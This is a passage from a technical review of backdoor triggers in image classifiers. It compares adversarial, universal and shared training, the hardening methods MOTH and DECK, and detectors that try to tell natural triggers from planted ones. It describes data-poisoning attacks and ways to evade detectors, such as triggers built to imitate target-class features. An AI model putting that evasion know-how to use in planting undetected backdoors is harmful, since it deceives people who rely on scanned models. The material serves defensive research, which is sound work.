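Tao and colleagues searched for patches in five ImageNet ResNet-50 models that other researchers had adversarially trained, each with a different L2 limit. At small L2 limits, they consistently found patches with success rates above 70%. At a limit of 5.0, the patch had to be much larger than the maximum size they had set from injected triggers, so it no longer counted. But that model classified only 56.13% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one.

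The limited protection is unsurprising, because a patch changes a few pixels by far more than the training allows for. If the training strengths use the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, the strongest training covered changes with an L2 norm of up to 5, while the 22 × 22 patch from the earlier example of trigger sizes has a norm of about 15.

Triggers that change an image's style were less predictable. Their success rate fell to 20% when the attacks used in training had a strength of 1.0, where ordinary accuracy was 70.43%, but was 60% at a strength of 3.0. Tao and colleagues infer that training against stronger attacks does not necessarily give more protection against natural triggers. There was only one model per strength, so an unlucky search for triggers at 1.0 could also explain the difference.

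*Model Orthogonalization*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues, reports that the TrojAI competition's organisers at NIST, the US standards agency, have used adversarial training since round 3 to suppress natural triggers in the models they produce. The share of clean models that the ABS scanner flagged still did not fall between rounds 2 and 3, although the scanner's looser size limit in round 3 may have hidden an improvement.

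### Training against one shared pattern

Adversarial training prepares a model for a separate attack on every image, which is more than it needs to resist a universal perturbation. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, express this as an inequality. For a given model and size limit,

ordinary loss ≤ loss under the worst single pattern ≤ loss under the worst separate changes

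The second step holds because an attacker who can choose a different change for each image can also choose the same change for every image. Lowering the loss on the right therefore limits the loss in the middle. But the model also learns to resist attacks that no single pattern could carry out, and this can lower its accuracy on ordinary images.

The direct alternative is to compute a new universal perturbation after every weight update and train on that. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) explains why this is impractical: an effective pattern often takes many rounds of optimisation, and training involves thousands of updates. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, avoid the problem by keeping one pattern throughout training and improving it a little at a time:

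1. Take a batch of training images and add the current pattern v to each, keeping the correct labels.
2. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.
3. Move every value of v by ε in the direction that raises the average loss.
4. Bring v back within the size limit.
5. Continue with the next batch and the same v.

Updating the pattern along with the weights takes twice the computation of ordinary training, because each needs its own gradient calculation. A faster version gets both gradients from one calculation, so it takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

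Shafahi and colleagues then computed new universal perturbations for each finished model. The table gives the results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with a new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack on each image | 91.42% | 51.0% |
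| Adversarial, seven-step attack on each image | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of the model trained on seven-step attacks by only about one percentage point, as expected from the inequality, but the training had already lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by eight points. Universal training gave more protection and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than two points.

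Universal training reduced accuracy on ordinary images more for ImageNet models. AlexNet's fell from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under attack, with a perturbation limit of 10, rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. Universal training raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under attack from 7.23% to 74.43%.

These figures count any wrong label as a failure. The test patterns were no stronger than those used in training, so a somewhat stronger pattern might still succeed. Mummadi and colleagues therefore measured how large a pattern had to be to cause errors on 75% of images.

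Shared adversarial training lies between computing a separate change for each image and computing a single pattern for all images. It divides each batch into groups and computes one pattern per group. For example, a batch of 128 images in groups of 64 gives two patterns. With groups of one, the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training. Shared adversarial training takes 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, no longer than ordinary adversarial training, whereas two earlier defences against universal perturbations took more than 3,000 seconds.

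The table gives the smallest pattern that new searches found for each model, measured by the largest change to any value.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Shared training, no loss of accuracy | Shared training, some loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 44.1 (accuracy 90%, down from 93.25%) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 8.4 | 15.0 | 25.64 (accuracy 72.74%, down from 77.57%) |

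The true minimum could be lower, because a better search might succeed with a smaller pattern. Still, the required size roughly tripled on both datasets, and the patterns became clearly visible. On CIFAR-10, the required size under ordinary adversarial training was only about 5 below that of shared training at the same accuracy.

Shafahi's method updates its pattern only once per batch, and Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether this is often enough to track the changing weights. The new attacks on Shafahi's models suggest that it is, at least for patterns within the training limit. The two studies used different networks and measures, so their figures cannot be used to rank the two methods.

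On ImageNet models hardened by shared or ordinary adversarial training, successful untargeted patterns also caused errors across many more labels. A single label therefore dominated less, and the patterns acted less like backdoor triggers.

Mummadi and colleagues tested a targeted pattern only on a different task, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The pattern had to make the network return the same false scene for every photograph. The smallest limit at which a pattern succeeded was 19.92 for the undefended network, 62.5 after adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training.

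The order was reversed against changes computed for each image. Adversarial training raised the required size to 11, but shared training raised it only to 5.9. The researchers argue that an attack on a single image can erase its details as well as add new ones. A universal pattern cannot erase the details of unseen images, so it has to add strong features of the target. Shared training mainly makes the network resistant to such additions.

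Training against universal perturbations may give little protection against natural patches, even though both work by adding features, because the training patterns are much fainter. In the worked linear example given earlier, the patch changed each value by about 127 on average, some 16 times the limit of 8 that Shafahi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues tested a method that certifies, or mathematically guarantees, correct answers under faint universal patterns. It certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images against those patterns but none of the images with a natural patch.

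### Hardening against inverted triggers

Model hardening trains directly on the larger patterns that trigger inversion finds. Tao, Liu and colleagues call their version MOTH, short for "model orthogonalization". They define the distance from one class to another as the size of the smallest trigger that turns most images of the first into the second. MOTH starts from a finished model and tries to increase these distances:

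1. Choose a pair of classes, such as turtle and bird, whose distance seems to have the most room to grow.
2. Search for a small trigger that turns turtles into birds and another that turns birds into turtles.
3. Stamp the triggers on images of the two classes and keep the correct labels.
4. Update the weights so that the model classifies the stamped images correctly.
5. Choose the next pair and repeat.

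Training on a large pattern can move the boundary between two classes too far, and the next round may then push it back. MOTH dampens this oscillation by training both directions together, which improved distance 29.72% more than a version that did not. ImageNet has 499,500 class pairs, so MOTH selects promising ones, which made hardening about nine times faster for a similar result. It also reuses triggers from earlier rounds.

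Across four standard datasets and six network designs, MOTH increased the average distance by 119.87% for normally trained models and by 52.87% for adversarially trained ones. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. MOTH also increased distances by 232.39% on 30 TrojAI models.

MOTH counts the pixels a trigger changes, so it is unsuited to triggers that change a whole image. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a second method for those. Like the searches for style triggers described earlier, it adjusts a layer between an encoder and a decoder until the classifier gives the target label. The classifier then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. The pixel changes differ from image to image, so these triggers are not strictly universal perturbations.

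DECK measures distance by how much the image changes in the feature space of a separate network. It raised the average distance by 60.99% for normally trained models and by 25.91% for adversarially trained ones, and lowered accuracy by 0.65%.

Examples in both papers allow a rough comparison with other training methods on ImageNet. Patch size is the sum of changes over the three colour channels, so the number of pixels is about a third of the patch size.

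| Training | Size of a patch that turns dogs into cats | Feature change that turns one fish picture into a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,058 | 19.97 |
| Universal adversarial | 1,118 | 22.85 |
| Adversarial | 1,598 | 36.24 |
| MOTH for patches, DECK for whole images | at least 1,981 | 61.57 |

Universal training works well against faint patterns but made the patch only 6% larger. Tao, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patterns it trains on, which have no target label and stay faint because of the limit on each pixel. The researchers applied MOTH to the adversarially trained model, so MOTH's figure includes the benefit of adversarial training.

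The developers of the hardening methods chose these examples, which may not be typical. In DECK's broader tests, the best of five competing methods increased distances by only 4.15% on average, so the fish picture probably makes adversarial training look better than it usually is.

The hardened ImageNet model was still vulnerable to small patches. For the three pairs of classes in the MOTH example, the patches had sizes of 1,981 to 2,368, or about 660 to 790 pixels, which is only 1.3% to 1.6% of a 224 × 224 image. Their appearance had changed more than their size would suggest. The patches for the normally trained model looked meaningless, those for the adversarially trained model included a bird's beak, and one for the MOTH model showed a bird's whole body. A person might also see a bird in that patch, which would make it more like an added object than a hidden weakness.

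### Which triggers hardening removes

In a 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues tested whether hardening a model against one kind of trigger protects it against others. They applied MOTH's procedure to a CIFAR-10 model but replaced its trigger search with their own, using patches to harden one model and style changes to harden another. They measured success rates with triggers newly generated for each model.

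| | Original model | Hardened on patches | Hardened on style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Sunrise-like style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Training on patches lowered their success rate by 68 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 2.03 points, slightly more than the "less than 2%" stated in the paper. It also nearly eliminated the effect of dynamic and input-aware triggers, which likewise change a limited number of pixels. If the success rates cover the whole test set, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

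Hardening a model against one type of trigger gave limited protection against the other. The sunrise-like style still worked on 73.28% of images after patch hardening, and patches worked on 82.12% after style hardening. A developer who wants protection against both would have to train on both, and the table does not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

Composite triggers, which mix two pictures, succeeded 100% of the time. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening removes low-level features the model relies on too heavily, whereas a composite trigger contains a real object. A classifier that recognises the object in half of a picture is arguably working correctly, so this success rate is weaker evidence against hardening than it first appears.

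The 26.93% figure warrants more caution because the same kind of search produced both the training and test patches. A model can learn to make a particular search fail without losing its triggers. The turtle-to-kangaroo searches showed how much the result can depend on the search method. Repeating the test with a different search method, such as pixel-level inversion, would show how much of the improvement is real.

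Methods designed to repair poisoned models helped much less. Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, then retrains the network on a small clean set. Tao and colleagues found that it hardly affected natural triggers, and two other repair methods gave similar results. Retraining on clean images does little to remove a feature that the network learned from clean images.

### Texture, training data and pre-training

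If natural triggers exploit low-level features, a model that relies more on overall shape should be harder to fool with a small patch. This argument usually starts from the claim that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that claim, using experiments that suppress particular kinds of visual information. If the paper is right, shifting a network from texture to shape may protect it less against patches than expected.

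Older experiments found a link between reliance on shape and resistance to attack. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture. It also reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary ImageNet pictures and stylized copies, which have painting-like textures in place of the original ones, was more accurate under attack than models trained only on the ordinary pictures. This is one of the more direct tests of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), but the attack computed a separate change for each picture rather than one universal patch.

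*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Yet many neurons in those networks still detected simple, low-level features and were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased. This may help explain why small patches survived moderate adversarial training in the ResNet-50 experiment. A direct test would be to train one network with and without stylized pictures and run the same patch search on both.

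The evidence on pre-training is mixed. In the 2025 test of patches that hide people from transformer classifiers, the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k resisted the patches better than its ImageNet-1k counterpart. The larger dataset may have helped, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. CLIP encoders, although trained on huge collections of web pictures, lost most of their accuracy on several datasets when one faint pattern was added to the images.

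Tao and colleagues suggest that a more diverse dataset, perhaps one with many unlabelled pictures, could reduce natural triggers, but they did not test this. They found patches for the three models trained on 80% of CIFAR-10 but report no matching search on a model trained on all the pictures, so their results do not show whether the amount of data matters.

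## Telling a natural trigger from an injected one

If a scanner finds a small pattern with a high success rate in a suspect model, that is weak evidence that somebody planted it. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found on a clean VGG16 covers less than 1% of the picture and works on almost 94% of images, and many planted triggers are larger. Liu and colleagues recovered triggers from five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models. The average size was 25.8 for the clean models and 19 for the poisoned ones, so a cutoff between the two would probably misclassify some models.

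A pattern's size is a much better guide to whether it was injected on some models than on others. Three papers report how often Neural Cleanse, which judges patterns by size, wrongly flagged clean models. Liu and colleagues ran it on models from the TrojAI competition. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-10 models and gave it the whole training set. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) used three datasets and ten images per class.

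| Clean models | Tested by | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for CIFAR-10 | Xu and colleagues | 0% |
| 10 for CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 28% |
| 10 for GTSRB, a set of traffic signs | Yang and colleagues | 38% |
| 10 for 40 classes of TinyImageNet | Yang and colleagues | 90% |
| 552 from TrojAI round 2 | Liu and colleagues | 60% |

The number of images may explain part of the spread, since a search with few images more easily finds patterns that work only on those images. A model with more labels also has more chances for one to stand out. Newer scanners are not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues report that the original version of BTI-DBF, a scanner from 2024, flagged every clean model as poisoned. Under the strictest rule they tried, the scanner still flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 60% of runs.

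### Why every test needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the training data, no test can distinguish a planted feature from one that occurs in the data naturally.

Suppose 500 of the bird photographs in a dataset have a yellow square in the corner. An attacker may have added the squares, or the photographs may come from a nature reserve whose cameras stamp a square on every picture. The pixels and labels are the same either way, so training with the same settings and random seed produces the same model. A test that uses only the data or the model must therefore give the same result in both cases.

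This rules out a test that works for every dataset and every attacker, but an investigator usually has some idea of what natural data look like and what attackers tend to do. Practical tests rely on assumptions based on such ideas, though these often go unstated. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is smaller than any pattern that works for the other labels. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and they use this assumption to search the data for poisoned examples. The camera stamp in the example could mislead such a search, because it too might be the strongest feature.

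### Comparing the trigger with real target-class images

The EX-RAY method (Liu et al., 2021) assumes that a natural trigger works through the features that already separate the two classes. For example, a beak makes the model classify a hummingbird as a junco because the model uses beaks to tell the birds apart. An injected trigger, such as a purple polygon, should work through other features.

The method splits the network at an inner layer. Let g(x) be the features of image x at that layer and h the rest of the network. A mask M gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. For an image s of the source class and an image t of the target class, the search looks for the smallest M that satisfies both of these conditions:

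h(M·g(t) + (1 − M)·g(s)) = target class

h(M·g(s) + (1 − M)·g(t)) = source class

Swapping the features in the mask therefore swaps the two labels. The second condition matters because a trigger can succeed by suppressing features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Take a trigger that a scanner has found for this pair of classes.
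2. Compute a mask M₁ from real images of the two classes.
3. Compute a mask M₂ from source-class images with and without the trigger.
4. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough: sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β·min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)).

If M₁ selects ten features, M₂ selects eight and they share six, the overlap is 6/8, or 75%. The trigger then counts as natural for any threshold β below 75%. Because the search for masks is partly random, a trigger also counts as natural if each mask can replace the other in more than 80% of cases. A model counts as clean if all its triggers are natural.

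Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS had found. The table lists the result for ABS alone, then for ABS with EX-RAY.

| Models and planted triggers | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254, 198 of 276 | 218, 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 2, photo filters | 260, 204 of 276 | 293, 32 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235, 200 of 252 | 208, 46 of 504 |
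| TrojAI round 3, photo filters | 213, 149 of 252 | 334, 39 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137, 105 of 143 | 355, 53 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, photo filters | 331, 242 of 361 | 376, 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7, 7 of 7 | 7, 0 of 17 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and up to 30% of the correct detections. In round 2, with Neural Cleanse as the scanner, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127.

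The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common poisoned models are. In the first row, a third of the models are poisoned, and 91% of alarms are correct after EX-RAY, compared with 54% before. If only one downloaded model in a hundred were poisoned, with the same error rates, about 17% of alarms would be correct after EX-RAY, compared with 2% before.

The competition's organisers also ran the combined method, EX-RAY with ABS, on hidden models, so those results are less likely to depend on tuning. The reported figure is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It was about 0.90 in all three rounds for EX-RAY with ABS, and 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 for ABS alone.

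The mask search accounts for only a modest part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of comparing internal features, and the best of these reached 84.7% accuracy on the polygons in round 2, compared with 88.3% for EX-RAY and 71.0% for ABS alone.

EX-RAY also helps when planted triggers are as large as ordinary objects, which requires a scanner to allow large patterns. ABS flagged all 25 CIFAR-10 models in one test, of which 20 were clean and five had composite triggers. EX-RAY kept the five correct detections and cut the false alarms from 20 to four. One planted trigger combined a car and an airplane to produce "bird", and the recovered pattern showed wheels, which have little in common with birds.

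Two errors show where the assumption fails. In one clean model, the source and target signs were so alike that an arbitrary smudge could change the label. The smudge was unrelated to the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In one poisoned model, the classes differed mainly in whether the border was red or white, and EX-RAY classified the planted polygon as natural because it was also red.

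### Steering the search away from the target class

EX-RAY sorts triggers after a scanner has found them. Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues published in December 2025, changes the search so that it finds fewer natural triggers. In a poisoned model, either the planted trigger or the class's own features can produce the target label, while every other label depends only on its own class's features. If the search has to avoid each class's own features, the target label should stand out because the planted trigger can still produce it.

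Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that scores an image y for label k as wₖ·y. They assume that each wₖ is a weighted sum of the training images for that label. For the attacker's label, the sum also contains a stamped image b:

w_target = (sum over clean images of the class) + α·b

The search is now limited to patterns orthogonal to all the clean images of the label being tested. Each ordinary label then scores exactly zero. The attacker's label still has a positive score, which comes from the part of b outside the span of that label's clean images.

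In real classifiers, training normally also pushes a label's weights away from images of other classes, so ordinary labels would not drop to zero. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 input values per image, so a strict rule might leave no patterns to search.

The practical version, which is less strict, uses ten clean images per class to learn which internal features are necessary and sufficient for the label. It then adds a penalty to the detector's usual loss. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the candidate image's internal features and those class features, with negative values counted as zero.

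The table shows how often three detectors wrongly flagged clean models, first without the penalty and then with it. PT-RED looks for the smallest faint pattern that moves images from one class to another. MMBD looks for an image that gives one label the largest possible lead over all the others.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28%, 30% | 38%, 26% | 90%, 72% |
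| PT-RED | 38%, 28% | 58%, 34% | 0%, 0% |
| MMBD | 14%, 4% | 24%, 14% | 22%, 12% |

The penalty lowered the false alarm rate in seven of the nine comparisons. It did not help Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse remained almost useless on TinyImageNet. Each percentage is based on 50 runs on only ten models. MMBD's fall from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a drop from seven false alarms to two, which one or two models could account for.

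CSO also helped to find poisoned models, whereas EX-RAY causes some to be missed. CSO raised MMBD's detection rate from 66% to 96% on CIFAR-10 models in which a BadNets trigger works on one source class. Yang and colleagues made detection harder by poisoning as few images as each attack allowed, which was 0.1% of the data in this case. UNICORN's developers had reported detecting 95% of BadNets models at a poisoning rate of 5%, but UNICORN detected only 54% of models with a universal BadNets trigger at a rate of 0.1%.

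A more selective attack also stamps the trigger on some images of other classes but leaves their labels correct, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only on the intended source class. MMBD detected 40% of BadNets models trained this way without the penalty and 70% with it. Natural differences between labels can hide a weak or selective backdoor because it leaves less for a detector to find.

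### Starting from a universal perturbation

Universal Soldier, by Xu and colleagues, addresses the same confusion between triggers and class features. In one of their examples, Neural Cleanse recovers a feature of the target class instead of the planted square. They explain that the search may miss the trigger if a class feature is about the same size. Their method first computes a targeted universal perturbation for each label in small steps, as in the 2016 algorithm, and then refines it with a mask and a size penalty. They expect the first stage to find the planted shortcut because the shortcut leads to the target from every class.

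According to the paper's conclusion, Universal Soldier caught 157 of 160 poisoned models, but the paper's tables list 175, of which it caught 171. In those tables, Neural Cleanse caught 148. More than half of the models Neural Cleanse missed had input-aware triggers, which change from image to image. Universal Soldier caught all 15 models with such triggers.

These results show better detection of planted triggers but provide little evidence about natural ones. Neither Universal Soldier nor Neural Cleanse flagged any of the 65 clean models, so the test could not show whether Universal Soldier reduces false alarms. Universal Soldier also still judges models by pattern size, and for simple squares it did not widen the gap between clean and poisoned models. Its average pattern size was 49 on clean CIFAR-10 models and 10 to 12 on poisoned ones, compared with 52 and about 9 for Neural Cleanse.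 All the planted backdoors were also meant to work on images of every class. A fairer trial would use the TrojAI models, where natural triggers cause most of the difficulty.

### Moving a pattern from one image to another

A test can measure how easily a search on single images finds a universal pattern, rather than how large the pattern is. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) computed perturbations for single images and applied them to other images. The perturbations transferred more readily in poisoned models than in clean ones, and the researchers used this difference to detect poisoned models in the TrojAI benchmark. A planted shortcut is available from every image, so a search that starts from one image is likely to find it. In a clean model, the easiest change usually depends on the image.

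Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, used a similar idea to find the attacker's label within a poisoned model. They first smooth the model by averaging its output F over copies of the image with different random noise δ:

G(x) = (1/N)·Σ F(x + δᵢ)

The next step is to find a pattern p of limited L2 norm that raises the smoothed classifier G's probability for a chosen label on one image. Smoothing helps because the gradients of a model that withstands noise tend to show recognisable features, which in a poisoned model include the trigger. The last step is to add p to other clean images and count how many receive the chosen label.

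The table gives success rates for the attacker's label, averaged over ten starting images.

| Poisoned model | Planted trigger | One-image search, no smoothing | One-image search, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI model, polygon | 100% | 36.00% | 88.00% |
| Two-label AlexNet, 30 × 30 square | 54.00% | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, nine pixels | 99.29% | 84.08% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, one pixel | 79.73% | 84.89% | 99.53% |

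Patterns computed for other labels barely worked on other images, as long as the size limit was reasonable. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter kept the best of eight settings, which raises the figures somewhat. The main limitation is that all four models were poisoned. The experiment shows that the attacker's label differs from the other labels in the same model, but a clean model's weakest label might also produce patterns that work on other images.

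That possibility is real because clean models have universal patterns of this size. The smoothed search allowed an L2 norm of 5 or 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The targeted universal perturbations that Park and colleagues computed on a clean classifier had a norm of about 6 on the same scale. The test therefore works only if a search over one image usually misses such patterns in a clean model. A stronger search, or one over a few images, could weaken the contrast.

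### Patterns that nobody planted in a poisoned model

Some patterns work because of the poisoning but differ from the attacker's trigger, so they are neither natural nor injected. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, looked for such patterns with an earlier version of smoothing, which also removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. They made large changes to a test image until the smoothed model gave a wrong label. A person then picked out patches of dense colour and either cropped them or built a new patch from their colours.

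On one poisoned ImageNet classifier, four patches made this way succeeded on 66.45% to 89.20% of images from outside the target class, while the attacker's own trigger succeeded on 72.60%. Sun and colleagues found a patch that beat the planted trigger on all six poisoned models they tried. When the planted trigger was a black and white pattern, the best substitute was a noisy crop that looked nothing like it and succeeded on 88.60% of images, compared with 75.80% for the original.

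The same procedure had little effect on a clean ImageNet classifier. The model's error rate was 1.84% with one patch and 8.04% with another. These rates count any wrong label, so the patches can't have sent a larger share of images from other classes to any single label. Models with 1,000 labels usually have much higher error rates, so this classifier probably had only a few labels. Tao and colleagues similarly reported a success rate of about 2% for a trigger-recovery method on a clean ImageNet model.

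A search that rarely finds natural triggers is less useful for studying them, but it is a better test for poisoning because the patterns it does find are stronger evidence of an attack. The evidence here is limited because a person chose the patches, and the paper does not measure how often different people would reach the same verdict.

Abad and colleagues explain such alternative triggers geometrically. They average a poisoned model's internal features over images with the planted trigger, subtract the average without it, and call the result the backdoor direction. Many different pixel changes can move the features in that direction. In one CIFAR-10 model, moving clean features 60% as far in that direction as the trigger normally moves them raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90%.

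One search method changes an image so that the target label becomes more likely and the image's features move along the backdoor direction. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the search succeeded on 99.78% of images, compared with 97.30% for the planted square trigger. After a repair method reduced the square's success rate to 11.73%, a new search still succeeded on 80.88% of images.

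These patterns are weaker evidence than the patches of Sun and colleagues because the search computes a new pattern for each image, and clean models are also vulnerable to changes computed for a single image. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models with only the planted trigger, which did no better than chance, and they do not report running the search on those models. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 model, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well as the search, with a success rate of 99.89%. Some of the search's success may therefore have nothing to do with the poisoning.

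Whether someone planted a pattern and whether someone poisoned the model are separate questions, because a recovered pattern that looks nothing like a deliberate trigger may still come from poisoning. A pattern that also works in a trigger-only test on a clean model is probably natural, but one that fails may still be natural, since most patches in the ImageNet transfer test failed to produce their target label on new models.

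### Retraining and input filters

Retraining may also help distinguish the two kinds of trigger. Liu and colleagues took the ten CIFAR-10 models from their size comparison, retrained them on stamped images with correct labels, and searched for triggers again. The average trigger size rose from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean models and from 19 to 97 in the poisoned ones. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points in the clean models and by 1.0 in the poisoned ones. A model doesn't need a planted link to classify clean images, whereas a natural trigger may use features that the model needs. These results come from only five models of each kind, so they suggest a difference but don't yet establish a test.

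STRIP is a filter that examines incoming images instead of the model. It blends each image with several clean ones and checks whether the label changes. A strong planted trigger keeps producing its label whichever images it is blended with, so the filter rejects images whose label is too stable. Tao and colleagues tried it on natural patches in 20 clean models. It missed at least 20% of the patched images on 16 of the 20 models.

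STRIP blends an input with other images and rejects it if the predicted label stays stable. Blending lowers a patch's contrast, and a natural patch may depend on that contrast more than a planted one does. STRIP still cannot establish whether a patch is natural or planted, because it would reject a very strong natural patch and let a weak planted trigger through.

### Triggers that imitate the target class

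EX-RAY and CSO both assume that a planted trigger has little in common with the target class, so an obvious way to evade them is to make the two similar. Liu and colleagues tested this against EX-RAY by planting an 8 × 8 patch in a CIFAR-10 model and adding a training loss that made the features of stamped images resemble those of real target-class images. They then tried to separate this model from 20 clean ones.

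| Weight of the added loss | Accuracy | Trigger success | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% | 20% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 97% | 65% |

EX-RAY detected the poisoned model every time, but it raised more and more false alarms, presumably because the threshold had to be looser, and it was no longer useful at the highest weight in the table. To achieve this, the attacker gave up seven percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer would notice only if they had a comparable clean model to check against.

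CSO did better in a different test. Yang and colleagues chose "dog" as the target label and blended random 8 × 8 pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. At the strongest blend, the stamped images had an average similarity of 0.64 to the dog class's features, close to the 0.67 that real dogs had to each other. MMBD with CSO still detected the attack in 90% of runs at that blend, and in every run at blends up to 0.5. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not train the model to hide the difference inside the network, so CSO may be less reliable against Liu and colleagues' stronger attack.

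A trigger that imitates a natural feature should matter less to Universal Soldier, which relies on size, and to TOP, which relies on patterns carrying over between images. A planted beak that works on any image is still a shortcut, even if it looks like a real bird's. But none of the papers described here tests either method against such a trigger. Sun and Kolter attacked their smoothed search using random noise or extra training to hide the trigger from the smoothing, and the search still recovered effective patterns. Manual inspection is more vulnerable, since a person who crops a beak from an image labelled "bird" may see nothing suspicious.

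The more closely a trigger imitates real features of the target class, the better it should work on a clean model, and the less it should need to be planted. The dog-face trigger succeeded on 100% of images at the strongest blend, but Yang and colleagues do not report its success on a clean model, so some of that effect may have existed before the poisoning.
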